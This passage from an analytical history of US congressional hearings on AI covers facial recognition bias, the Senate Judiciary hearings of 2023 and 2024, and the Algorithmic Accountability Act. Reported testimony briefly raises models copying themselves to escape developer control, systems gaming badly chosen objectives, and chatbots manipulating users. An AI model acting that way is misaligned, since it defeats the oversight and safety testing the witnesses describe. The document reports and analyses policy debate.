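Garvie's evidence was more about police practice than software. New York police had searched for a man suspected of stealing beer by submitting a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom they thought he resembled. At least six jurisdictions submitted artists' sketches. Garvie argued that better algorithms would not solve this problem if officers kept submitting bad pictures. In one case from the Washington County Sheriff's Office, the software rated one man a 90% match and another a 70% match, and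 the second man was charged. Prosecutors must give the defence evidence that might help the accused, which includes a better match with somebody else, but public defenders told Garvie that they usually didn't know whether police had used facial recognition at all. She said the technology had been involved in close to 3,000 arrests in New York.

The witnesses wanted different remedies. Buolamwini called for a moratorium on police use until scientists could show that the technology was mature. Guliani wanted one until Congress had debated which uses to permit, if any, and Garvie also supported a pause. Ferguson proposed a permanent ban on scanning people without individual suspicion, but he would have let police search for a particular suspect if they had probable cause and a sworn statement. Alexander preferred training and standards to a moratorium, which he worried would sacrifice the technology's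 benefits along with its flaws. After Cummings told him that police were relying on a "defective" system, he conceded that a pause might be worth considering if the problems were as serious as the panel believed.

Republicans were at least as alarmed as Democrats, though for their own reasons. Jim Jordan of Ohio, the senior Republican, objected that no elected official had approved the FBI's access to state driving licence photographs, and linked the danger to the Internal Revenue Service's past targeting of people for their political beliefs. He called for a "time out". Thomas Massie of Kentucky said he worried about what would happen if the software worked perfectly. Meadows told the witnesses that they had hit "the sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together", and Cummings welcomed the remark. When Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, said at the end that Congress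 had to get something done, Cummings promised that it would.

The second hearing, on 4 June 2019, dealt with government use of facial recognition, with witnesses from the FBI, the Transportation Security Administration, GAO and NIST. Carolyn Maloney, the New York Democrat who succeeded Cummings as chair, later said it had shown that agencies used the technology widely, with very little openness about how and why.

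On 15 January 2020, Maloney chaired the third hearing, which covered commercial use. The witnesses were Brenda Leong of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit; Charles Romine of NIST; Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University; Daniel Castro of a technology policy think tank; and Jake Parker of the security industry's trade association. This was the first panel in the series to include industry. Maloney promised to introduce and mark up a bill "in the very near future" (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, 2020). Jordan said Republicans had their own bill, which would require transparency about the federal government's purchase and use of the software.

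### Why no federal law followed

Congress passed no law limiting facial recognition, even though the senior members of both parties on the committee had asked for one. This was probably because they agreed that the technology was dangerous but not on how to regulate it. Jordan wanted to restrain the government and told the January hearing that he had no intention of unnecessarily hampering technology in the private sector, but Maloney had called that hearing to examine the private sector. The kind of bill Jordan described would also have left out most police, since they work for states and cities. Garvie had testified that most state and local police forces with these systems had bought them with federal money. Congress could therefore have reached them by attaching conditions to grants, but that would have required a much more intrusive bill.

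A deeper disagreement concerned what was wrong with the technology. Those concerned about inaccuracy could accept police use once the software passed testing, but for those concerned about surveillance, greater accuracy made the problem worse. Meadows made the surveillance argument to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform in January. He predicted, far too optimistically, that companies would eliminate false positives within months, and said his real concern was that the government would correctly identify a colleague and misuse the result. Whittaker, a critic of the industry from the left, had told the Science Committee much the same about perfectly accurate systems. The parties therefore agreed more on surveillance than on bias, the issue that had drawn several Democrats to the subject.

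They also disagreed about state and local law. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using facial recognition a week before the first hearing. Ferguson wanted Congress to set a minimum that states and cities could strengthen, and other witnesses made similar points. Jordan complained that local bans would create a patchwork of laws and impede legitimate uses, and he wanted a national consensus. The committee did not settle whether a federal law should preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject.

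Chance also played a part. Cummings died in October 2019. In March 2020 Meadows left the House to become White House chief of staff, and Jordan moved to lead the Republicans on the Judiciary Committee. Within a year of the first hearing, the members who had done most to build the agreement were gone, and the pandemic had taken over the congressional calendar. In June 2020 four Democrats, including Markey, introduced a bill to halt federal use of facial recognition and withhold grants from police forces that kept using it. The bill had no Republican sponsor when introduced and did not become law.

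### The House Science hearing of June 2019

The Science Committee's hearing covered a wider range of topics. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, counted 24 concrete recommendations in the witnesses' statements. Whittaker made four of them on behalf of AI Now and gave her reasons for each in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2019).

She wanted lawmakers to require an algorithmic impact assessment before any public agency or private company acquired or used an AI system. AI Now had drawn the idea from environmental, human rights, privacy and data protection practice. An agency would study a system's likely effects and let the public comment before committing to buy it, and would keep monitoring it afterwards because the setting in which people use it can change. Canada had already adopted the framework for government. The timing matters because an unfavourable assessment is much easier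 to ignore after an agency has signed a contract and perhaps retrained its staff.

Whittaker also asked that technology companies waive trade secrecy where it blocked oversight. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, doubted that this was practical when American companies were competing with China. Whittaker answered that access should go to independent auditors, researchers looking for bias, and those studying where customers use licensed AI, not to everyone. She also wanted companies to tell consumers which systems helped make decisions about them and who the vendor was, and she asked for stronger protection of whistleblowers and conscientious objectors inside technology companies. Employee protests had pushed Google to drop a Pentagon contract, and Whittaker, who had helped to organise Google workers, regarded such pressure as one of the few checks that existed.

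Whittaker's examples were mostly of government decisions. Arkansas had used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give chronically ill patients on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Because of an error, many were given far too few hours, and some were left in their own waste or unable to reach food. The error came to light after Legal Aid lawyers sued and audited the system. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used a risk score to advise officers whether to detain or release immigrants. In 2017 the agency changed the program so that it could only recommend detention, and that year it detained more than 43,000 immigrants without criminal records, over three times as many as the year before. The Arkansas case is good evidence for impact assessments, since a competent review could have found the error. The immigration case is weaker evidence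 about algorithms, because the new administration was tightening enforcement anyway and the software may only have carried out its policy. But it supports her broader argument that making a system fairer on paper achieves little if the people who control it can change it at will.

Buolamwini proposed an "AI accountability tax" of 0.5% on the revenue of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple. Her written statement estimated that it would raise $4.4 billion a year to fund research in the public interest and help people harmed by AI. She wanted a tax rather than voluntary contributions because of her dispute with Amazon. The company was by then sponsoring a government research programme on fairness in AI, and she wrote that Amazon's involvement made her less inclined to seek money from the programme. The tax would have given researchers more independence, but a company would have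 paid the same whether or not its products were fair, so the tax itself would not have rewarded companies for fixing them. She suggested adding it to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before Congress that would have required large companies to assess their automated systems.

Georgia Tourassi, who ran a health data institute at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed that the national laboratories test medical algorithms and the data behind them. She pointed to the Human Genome Project, which had funded work on the ethical and legal consequences of genetics as part of its own programme. All five Republicans who asked questions began with Tourassi or Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, rather than Whittaker or Buolamwini. This may only reflect their interest in research and competition with China, which most of them asked about. Jim Baird of Indiana, who spoke for the Republicans,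 had called in his opening statement for a thorough examination of bias.

### OpenAI's testimony on bias

Clark's opening statement did not mention AGI, though Brockman, also of OpenAI, had urged the committee a year earlier to take its early arrival seriously. Clark repeated OpenAI's figure for the growth in computing power, but only to show how much industry was investing, and he spent most of his time on current failures. Image recognition systems that identified products from rich countries failed on those from poor ones. Speech systems did badly with heavy accents. In one study, researchers inserted an elephant into a picture of a room, and the software began to misidentify other objects there.

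He asked the government to work with universities and industry on better tests, such as algorithmic impact assessments. He also wanted it to invest in its own measurement and benchmarks, possibly through NIST, so that an agency could regularly tell the public what AI systems were good at, what they were bad at "and, most crucially, who they're failing". Finally, he asked for research grants that brought social scientists, lawyers and philosophers together with engineers. The committee had asked about a different subject, so the change of emphasis does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had changed its mind about AGI.

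Representative Beyer returned to the risks of advanced AI with what he called "the Skynet question", after the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. He asked what to do when AI was running the rest of people's lives. Clark said that systems were becoming more capable and that people would at some point give them more autonomy. He thought the responsible course was to build institutions now that would be "robust to really powerful AI systems". He therefore wanted large-scale testing of the systems already in use, which governments could draw on as the technology changed, and he compared this to weather forecasting. In effect, he was telling a Democratic committee interested in bias that the institutions and tests used to measure bias would later be used to measure danger. This is the clearest contemporary statement of the enabling explanation, and Clark later co-founded the AI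 company Anthropic. It is evidence that somebody intended the connection, but not that Congress acted on it.

Beyer then asked Buolamwini whether consciousness might emerge in AI. She replied that such worries sometimes miss "the real-world issues of dumb AI", and cited a study in which pedestrian-tracking software was more likely to miss children than adults. Beyer thanked her but still wanted a further recommendation on the long-term problem. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, said that humanity was in the position of the Neanderthals, about to meet a superior intelligence, and that a car's failure to avoid a child was no reason to dismiss the prospect. He asked what share of AI research went into preventing self-awareness and ambition. Clark described OpenAI's safety team and its work on systems that meet an objective in harmful ways, the problem Brockman had illustrated with the boat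 race. Sherman said he did not want to be replaced by "a really nice new form of intelligence".

Only two of the sixteen members who asked questions, Beyer and Sherman, raised advanced AI. Both were Democrats, whereas a Republican chair had spoken of losing control the year before. Buolamwini's answer comes closest to showing that bias displaced the subject of advanced AI, since she argued that one concern could distract from the other. But nobody stopped Beyer or Sherman from pursuing advanced AI, and Sherman spent nearly all of his time on it. The hearing's title and choice of witnesses did more to set the balance between the two subjects than anything said during the hearing.

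### Deepfakes, lending and trustworthy AI

Other committees also took up AI in this period. On 13 June 2019 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. A few weeks earlier, a video of Speaker Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that her speech sounded slurred, had spread widely online. Making it took no sophisticated AI, but it gave members an idea of what better tools might do to an election. Clark also testified at this hearing, alongside a computer scientist, a law professor and a specialist in foreign influence. The committee was concerned with deliberate deception and national security, so it took up AI misuse without going through the debate on bias. Two weeks later, when a Republican asked about deepfakes at the House Science Committee hearing, Clark said that Congress could have had the conversation two years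 earlier if someone had been following the research, and that similar surprises were on the way.

The House Financial Services Committee set up an AI task force in 2019 under Bill Foster, the former physicist who had told the 2018 hearing that a huge leap was coming. Much of its work concerned lending and insurance, and in February 2020 it held a hearing on reducing bias in financial algorithms. Its members started from a firmer position than those working on facial recognition, because federal law had banned discrimination in lending since the 1970s. They could ask how regulators should apply that law when a lender's software uses postcodes or shopping habits that correlate with race. Foster took an interest in both advanced AI and bias, and did not treat them as competing concerns.

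The clearest results came from outside Congress. After the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 and the protests that followed, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a federal law. The protests were the immediate cause, but the audits had already given these companies' products a bad reputation. Several cities followed San Francisco in passing bans.

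Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act, the bipartisan research strategy that Baird had promised at the 2019 hearing, which gave NIST work on standards. It did not turn any of Whittaker's four recommendations into a general duty on companies or enact the tax Buolamwini had proposed. The Algorithmic Accountability Act never reached a floor vote. As in 2018, members found it easier to agree on research and measurement than on obligations for the companies and agencies that used AI.

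On 29 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on trustworthy AI. The chair was Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat who had sponsored a resolution on ethical AI in 2019. The witnesses came from NIST, Georgia Tech, the US Chamber of Commerce and Credo AI, a company that sells tools for managing AI risk. They discussed how organisations could identify and reduce the risks of systems already in use. NIST was finishing a voluntary framework for doing this.

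## The hearings after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024, and who was invited

Republicans took control of the House five weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Democrats kept the Senate, so both parties chaired committees that took up AI in 2023. Many of these committees now asked about chatbots, and some witnesses answered with warnings about weapons and loss of control. How often discrimination also came up depended a good deal on the committee.

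### Panels with room for both concerns

Two committees held AI hearings on 8 March 2023. One was the Senate Homeland Security Committee, chaired by Gary Peters, who had been the senior Democrat at the Senate's first AI hearing in 2016. He invited three witnesses. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation with long ties to the military, spoke about threats to national security. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, were more concerned with automated decisions, such as those about jobs and public benefits. Venkatasubramanian had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of White House principles from 2022 that includes protection from algorithmic discrimination.

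On the same day, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired a House Oversight subcommittee hearing and read an opening statement that ChatGPT had written. The full committee had held the facial recognition hearings under Democratic chairs. Mace's witnesses were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; Aleksander Mądry, an MIT computer scientist; Scott Crowder of IBM; and Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the only one from an advocacy group. Hickok said the country was not ready for a technological revolution, the question posed in the hearing's title, because it lacked the necessary safeguards, laws and government expertise.

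The House Science Committee heard a wider range of views on 22 June 2023. Frank Lucas, now its chair, said that progress in AI need not come at the expense of "safety, security, fairness, or transparency". Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat, listed both concerns together, as Hendrix recorded in *Transcript* (2023). She began with misinformation and discrimination, moved on to cybersecurity and longer-term risks to the economy and national security, and finished with the "existential risks" that some people had raised. She then chose copyright as the one concrete problem she wanted to address that day.

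Matheny testified again and was far more specific than any witness had been in 2018. He wanted developers to assess risks before training very large models and to run safety evaluations before releasing them. He also wanted companies to report their largest training runs, such as those using more than 10^26 operations, and cloud providers to check the identity of customers who trained large models. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure as a reporting threshold that October. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning accountability work and founded an auditing company, came from the same field as the witnesses who had testified on bias. She argued for giving independent researchers access to models.

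Two of the other witnesses were financially connected. Clement Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Shahin Farshchi is a partner at Lux Capital, which had led Hugging Face's latest funding round. Delangue defended open models and mentioned tools on his platform that detect gender and racial bias. Farshchi worried mainly that Google, Amazon and Microsoft would use their control of computing power to entrench themselves. The fifth witness, Dewey Murdick, directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

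Committees that had worked on bias could therefore add frontier risk to their agenda without dropping bias, much as layering would predict. Lucas and Lofgren both presented the new hearing as continuing the committee's work on the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. But members can name a risk in an opening statement without committing to act on it, so their questions and the proposals they take up are better evidence of what they care about.

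### Altman, Marcus and Montgomery, May 2023

The hearing that did most to publicise frontier risk took place on 16 May 2023, before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Senator Blumenthal chaired it, with Josh Hawley of Missouri as the senior Republican. Blumenthal began by playing a recording in which a software clone of his voice read a text written by ChatGPT, warning that algorithmic biases "can perpetuate discrimination and prejudice". When asked why it had chosen those themes, ChatGPT had cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). In his own remarks, Blumenthal mentioned housing discrimination once, in a list of harms, and said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs.

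Hawley said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet reached the public. This directly supports the independence explanation, at least on timing. Senators also wanted to avoid repeating a failure over social media, not bias. Blumenthal, Durbin, Coons, Graham and others said that Congress had acted too late, and several blamed Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

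Sam Altman asked for regulation. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading for it before. Altman proposed a new agency that would license developers of models above a certain capability level and could revoke their licences. The models would have to pass safety tests, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where to set the threshold for licensing. Altman said that computing power would be the easiest measure, although the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on dangerous abilities, and suggested manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

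Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing because of what AGI might do, not what existing models could do. The proposal would therefore have placed little burden on OpenAI at first. He also asked senators to exempt small companies and open-source projects, which partly answers the objection that an industry leader was seeking rules to keep out competitors.

Altman was vaguer about the danger. Blumenthal quoted his statement that superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman replied by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, then told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment and that he still had not said what it was. Altman answered that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could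 happen in many ways, but he did not describe any of them.

Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a longstanding critic of claims about AI, worried most about millions of people using unreliable systems. He cited a chatbot that had asked a suicidal man why he had not killed himself sooner. He wanted a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before a company could offer a model to 100 million people. He also wanted an agency to monitor the product after release, with the power to recall it, and the government to fund research on making AI safe.

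Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, proposed the main remedy from the bias hearings, which was to require companies to carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses and show how their systems performed on tests for bias. She wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself, and she saw no need for a new agency. Lindsey Graham, the senior Republican on the full committee, could not understand how anyone could say that about "the most transformative technology maybe ever". Hirono made the better objection that the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud. An impact assessment works when a buyer knows what the system is for, as a state does when it buys software to allocate home care, but a general-purpose model has no single use to assess.

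Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, did the most to keep bias in the discussion. He asked how well the companies' models served people who spoke languages other than English, warned that an unrepresentative workforce could build tools that worsened existing inequities, and reminded colleagues that older kinds of AI still mattered. He was also attending a Homeland Security hearing on the government's use of AI, held at the same time. One witness there, Richard Eppink of the ACLU of Idaho, had sued the state over a formula that cut disabled people's Medicaid budgets. The hearing where Altman testified did not cover automated benefit decisions.

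Blumenthal did borrow one tool from the facial recognition debate. He cited NIST's public tests of that software as a useful scorecard and asked whether independent laboratories could produce something similar for chatbots. Altman and Marcus both liked the idea. The enabling explanation predicts this sort of reuse, though one example from one senator is weak evidence that the earlier hearings led him to it.

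Late in the hearing, Hawley read out his list of harms: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He left out discrimination, weapons and loss of control. Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman agreed that most of the time had been spent on current risks. Bias and frontier risk both got less time than elections, jobs, copyright and children's safety, so the May hearing is poor evidence that frontier risk was crowding out bias.

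### Amodei, Bengio and Russell, July 2023

The balance shifted toward frontier risk at the subcommittee's next AI hearing, on 25 July, which had the fullest discussion of the subject in the series. Blumenthal said that people at home kept telling him AI was "scary", and that the image of a machine out of control held their attention. He had come to believe that the country needed a regulator that would also fund research on countermeasures. The Senate Judiciary Committee published the record as *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the same title it gave the record of the previous hearing.

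Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, described bias, privacy and misinformation as short-term risks, the misuse of AI for science and engineering as a medium-term risk, and autonomous systems that might threaten humanity as a longer-term one. He concentrated on misuse. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He said that some of the steps require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, which helps to keep the public safe. Existing models could supply some of this knowledge, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", and he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years.

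He gave no figures in his opening statement, and publishing the details of such a study is risky, so senators had to take much of this on trust. The forecast also assumed that a recent trend would continue. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That supports the direction of the forecast, but not its strongest version, that models would supply every missing step.

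Amodei asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI chips and to require safety tests before the release of any powerful new model, with outside testers and government security experts taking part. He also wanted money for NIST and others to improve the tests, which he said were in their infancy. He had no preference between a new agency and an existing one, as long as the rules were in place by 2025 or 2026. He thought a testing system that began with one danger could later cover many others. Clark had argued the reverse in 2019, starting from tests of systems already in use.

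Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2019 letter defending Buolamwini's audit, told the senators he used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could be a few years or a few decades. He asked for licences, independent audits and as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Because some people would ignore any rules, he also wanted several secure laboratories in allied countries to work on defences against rogue AI. He estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but did not explain the calculation.

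Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke about control. A system that achieves a badly chosen objective can do harm, as in Brockman's boat race. Russell's example was social media algorithms, which companies trained to maximise clicks and which, he argued, learned to manipulate users. His main remedy was compulsory recall. If a system broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists to build biological weapons, regulators would take it off the market until its developer could show that the violation would never happen again. He reasoned that no agency could match the roughly $10 billion a month going into AGI start-ups, but that the threat of recall would make companies spend their own money on understanding their systems. Russell said it was no excuse that nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a large language model.

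Each of the three briefly mentioned bias or discrimination in his opening statement, as something current or already familiar. Russell offered to discuss it, but the senators did not accept the offer. They asked about elections, scams, music copyright, Google's stake in Anthropic and the danger to chip supplies if China invaded Taiwan. The closest any senator came to discussing discrimination was when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said that the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before a song by a woman appeared.

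Hawley also raised the treatment of workers who label data, a longstanding concern among critics of the industry's ethics. He cited a report that Kenyan contractors had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual material for ChatGPT.

Advocates of action on frontier risk did not ask Congress to ignore bias. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, welcomed the hearing in a statement by its director, Aguirre (2023), *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*. He named discrimination and disinformation as current harms that advanced AI could make worse, and warned of catastrophic and existential risks. A short statement could easily mention both concerns, but covering both in two hours of questions would have required a senator or witness who wanted to spend time on discrimination.

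### Smith, Dally and Hartzog, and the later hearings

By 12 September 2023, when the subcommittee met again, Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework for an AI law centred on a licensing agency. The framework still addressed discrimination indirectly, by making companies liable when their products violated civil rights. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed it. He wanted licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, and a "safety brake" that would work like a circuit breaker on any AI running critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid.

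William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, told the subcommittee that uncontrollable AGI was "science fiction, not reality", because people would always decide how much power to give to AI. Few witnesses in the series rejected the premise of frontier risk so plainly. But people can hand over power to a system without understanding what it will do, which was the problem Russell had described. Dally also said that no country or company controlled a choke point in AI development. In May, Altman had told senators almost the opposite, that the limited supply of competitive chips gave the United States leverage to set international standards. NVIDIA sells those chips around the world, so it had a strong interest in what senators concluded.

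Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, criticised the remedies proposed in the earlier debate over algorithmic bias. He said transparency, ethical principles and efforts to reduce bias were "vital, but they are only half measures", according to the transcript published by Miller (2023) in *Transcript*. He considered audits and assessments necessary, but argued that companies turn them into box-ticking exercises that leave harmful business models in place, so the law also needs meaningful liability. The criticism applies equally to safety tests for frontier models if a company can choose its own tests and judge its own results. Smith, who spoke before him, had already quoted the phrase about half measures with approval.

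Smith and Altman later moved away from this position. In May 2025, both urged the Senate Commerce Committee to take a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025) described in *Transcript* as a notable shift for leaders such as Altman. Their 2023 testimony is good evidence of what companies would say when regulation looked likely, but weaker evidence of what they would support once it no longer did.

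The subcommittee devoted its next two hearings, in early 2024, to journalism and to election deepfakes. At the last hearing in the series, on 17 September 2024, it heard from people who had worked inside AI companies. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists four: Helen Toner of CSET, who had been on OpenAI's board when it briefly dismissed Altman; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, a policy adviser who had worked at Meta.

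Toner told senators that many people inside the leading companies took the prospect of AGI seriously, while outsiders tended to dismiss it. Saunders thought AGI might be as little as three years away. He said that because of weak security at OpenAI, hundreds of engineers could at times have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Like Whittaker in 2019, he asked for protection for employees who took such concerns to the government.

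Mitchell's background was in research on bias. She had led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author, and had devised a way of documenting how a model performs for different groups of people. At the hearing she argued for more rigorous analysis of AI systems' data and likely effects. She was the clearest representative of bias research in the series, and she testified 16 months after the subcommittee's first hearing.

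### Leach's study of the six hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the most detailed analysis of the Judiciary series. Leach used recordings of all six hearings, 15 hours in total, to study what shared understandings of AI appeared in them. She classified the witnesses by affiliation, then picked out passages, usually about three lines long, and grouped them into themes. She drew on the political theorist Steven Lukes's argument that power includes shaping what people believe their interests to be, and on Langdon Winner's work on how early beliefs about a technology limit later choices.

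Leach found three assumptions that industry witnesses put forward and senators adopted. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said that current systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change, but Blumenthal left out that caveat when he repeated such hopes. The second was that AI's development is inevitable. Dally and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, both said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Blumenthal dismissed the idea of a pause because companies were in a "gold rush". She calls the third AI nationalism, the belief that American companies building AI are serving the country's values against China's. She concludes that together these assumptions allowed the present harms of AI, including discrimination and environmental damage, to go largely unconsidered.

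Leach's count of witnesses needs correcting. She gives industry's share as ten of sixteen in the text, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, three at each of the first three hearings and four at each of the others. She labels eight of them (38%) simply as industry. The share rises to 52% with Marcus, Bengio and Mitchell, who have industry as one of two labels, and to 62% with Toner and Saunders, whom she labels as formerly in industry. That is almost the same as ten of sixteen, but this widest group includes people who had come to criticise the companies they used to work for. Only the looser definitions come near to supporting her statement that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry".

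Even 38% is more than four times the corporate share that Ban and colleagues found across all committees. The only government official on Leach's list is New Hampshire's secretary of state. The list also has no current member of a civil society group, except arguably Harris, whose post at the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy Hendrix lists as current.

Leach's critical stance also affects her reading of the testimony. She regards the term "AI" as marketing and holds that models copy rather than learn. She looked for understandings that rested on ideas of technological progress or on industry's view of the public interest, so she was likely to find them. She doesn't report how often each appeared, and she had no equivalent category for warnings, which took up much of the July hearing. She also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider rules to slow AI or limit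 the companies' power. Yet Altman proposed a licence that an agency could revoke, and licensing was the first item in Blumenthal's framework. Leach could fairly answer that Altman's licences would not have slowed OpenAI at the time.

Her conclusion is sound for discrimination, which senators seldom asked about, but too broad for present harms in general. The subcommittee gave two whole hearings to journalism and election deepfakes and most of another to current risks. She argues that promises of future benefits pushed discrimination aside, and her study does not show that talk of catastrophe did.

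### Who returned and who did not

Under the enabling explanation, witnesses on bias should have returned, but none of those the House Oversight and Science committees called to testify about facial recognition and bias in 2019 and 2020 are among the 21 people on Leach's list. The missing witnesses include Buolamwini, Whittaker, Garvie, Guliani and Ferguson, whose evidence had done the most to define the problem.

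A Senate subcommittee has no particular reason to call the House's old witnesses, and some had taken new jobs, including Whittaker, who became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022. The House Science Committee is a fairer comparison because it held a broad AI hearing in both periods. None of its four witnesses from June 2019 returned in June 2023. Two of the four had been critics of biased systems, but only one of the five in 2023, Chowdhury, had a comparable background. Two others, Matheny and Murdick, ran organisations that study national security. The change of majority may explain part of this difference, but Lucas had also been on the committee in 2019 and did not present the new hearing as a break with its earlier work.

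Organisations came back more often than individuals, usually before other committees. Eppink testified for the ACLU at Homeland Security, and Whittaker's former institute, AI Now, sent Amba Kak to a House Energy and Commerce hearing on data privacy and AI in October 2023. Companies returned more consistently. OpenAI had testified in 2016, 2018 and 2019, Microsoft in 2016 and NVIDIA in 2018, and all three were back in the Judiciary series. The newcomers, apart from Anthropic, were mostly research bodies with an interest in security or advanced AI, such as RAND, CSET and Bengio's institute in Montreal.

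Advocacy groups that were not invited to testify could still submit written material. The printed record of the Senate Judiciary Committee's May 2023 hearing includes letters from the Future of Life Institute, the consumer group Public Knowledge and a member of the union at Google's parent company. It also includes a report of more than 1,200 pages by Hickok's Center for AI and Digital Policy. Few senators are likely to have read a report of that length, and they could not question it as they could a witness. Researchers who were not invited to testify could also have contact with Congress outside the hearings. Raji, who co-wrote the second face analysis audit, attended the first of the Senate's closed AI Insight Forums that September.

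Some people testified in both periods, but the critics of biased systems did not. Schmidt had appeared before Congress in 2021 as chair of a national commission on AI and security. Clark testified on bias for OpenAI in 2019, and in 2025 he testified for Anthropic on the dangers of powerful AI.

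## From impact assessments to frontier risk evaluations in bills

Critics of biased systems rarely testified again after 2022, but their proposals could still have influenced later bills on frontier AI. Bill text is a good place to check because drafters often copy from earlier laws and proposals, and copied wording is easier to trace than influence on a senator's thinking. The main bill on algorithmic bias was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Democrats have introduced in four versions since 2019. Senators published outlines for frontier AI legislation in 2023 and 2024, and members of Congress introduced bills in 2025 and 2026 that would require tests or audits of the most capable models. By September 2026, Congress had passed none of them.

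### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act on 10 April 2019, and Representative Yvette Clarke sponsored it in the House. In a floor statement, Wyden (2019) called it "a critical first step" against biased or discriminatory algorithms. The bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to make large companies carry out impact assessments of high-risk automated systems.

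Researchers proposed algorithmic impact assessments and the bill adopted them before hearings publicised the idea. AI Now published its framework for the assessments in 2018, and Wyden and Booker introduced their bill in 2019, a month before that year's first facial recognition hearing. When Whittaker recommended compulsory assessments to the House Science Committee that June, she cited the bill in her written testimony as evidence that governments were already considering them.

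The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) that small firms can do as much harm as large ones. It wanted Congress to study the problem before legislating. The House version of the bill had 32 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans, and it died in a subcommittee, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan (*Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, 2019).

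Later versions were more detailed. Tech Brew's *The Algorithmic Accountability Act is back* (2022) reported that the 2022 bill would have required a company to describe the manual process its algorithm was replacing and explain why the change was necessary. Wyden introduced the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) with eleven other Democrats, some of whom worked on both agendas that year. Gary Peters had chaired the Homeland Security hearing that March, and Booker and Mazie Hirono took part in the Judiciary Committee's hearings on AI.

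The 2023 text applies to companies based on how they use software. It covers "critical decisions", meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to employment, education, housing, credit, healthcare, utilities or legal services, among other things. A company that uses software to make these decisions falls under the Act if it has more than $50 million in average annual receipts, is worth more than $250 million, or uses identifying information about more than a million people for this purpose. The thresholds are much lower for vendors that supply these companies, at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in value. The thresholds partly address the objection about small firms.

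A larger gap is that the FTC generally has no power over government agencies, so the 2023 Act would not have covered Arkansas's home-care algorithm or the immigration agency's risk score, two of Whittaker's main examples.

Companies would assess their systems before and after deploying them, and send the FTC a summary before first use and every year afterwards. They could keep the full assessment private, but the FTC would publish selected details in a searchable repository, including the type of decision and a link to any instructions for contesting it. The agency would hire at least 50 people for a new Bureau of Technology and treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices. It would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that.

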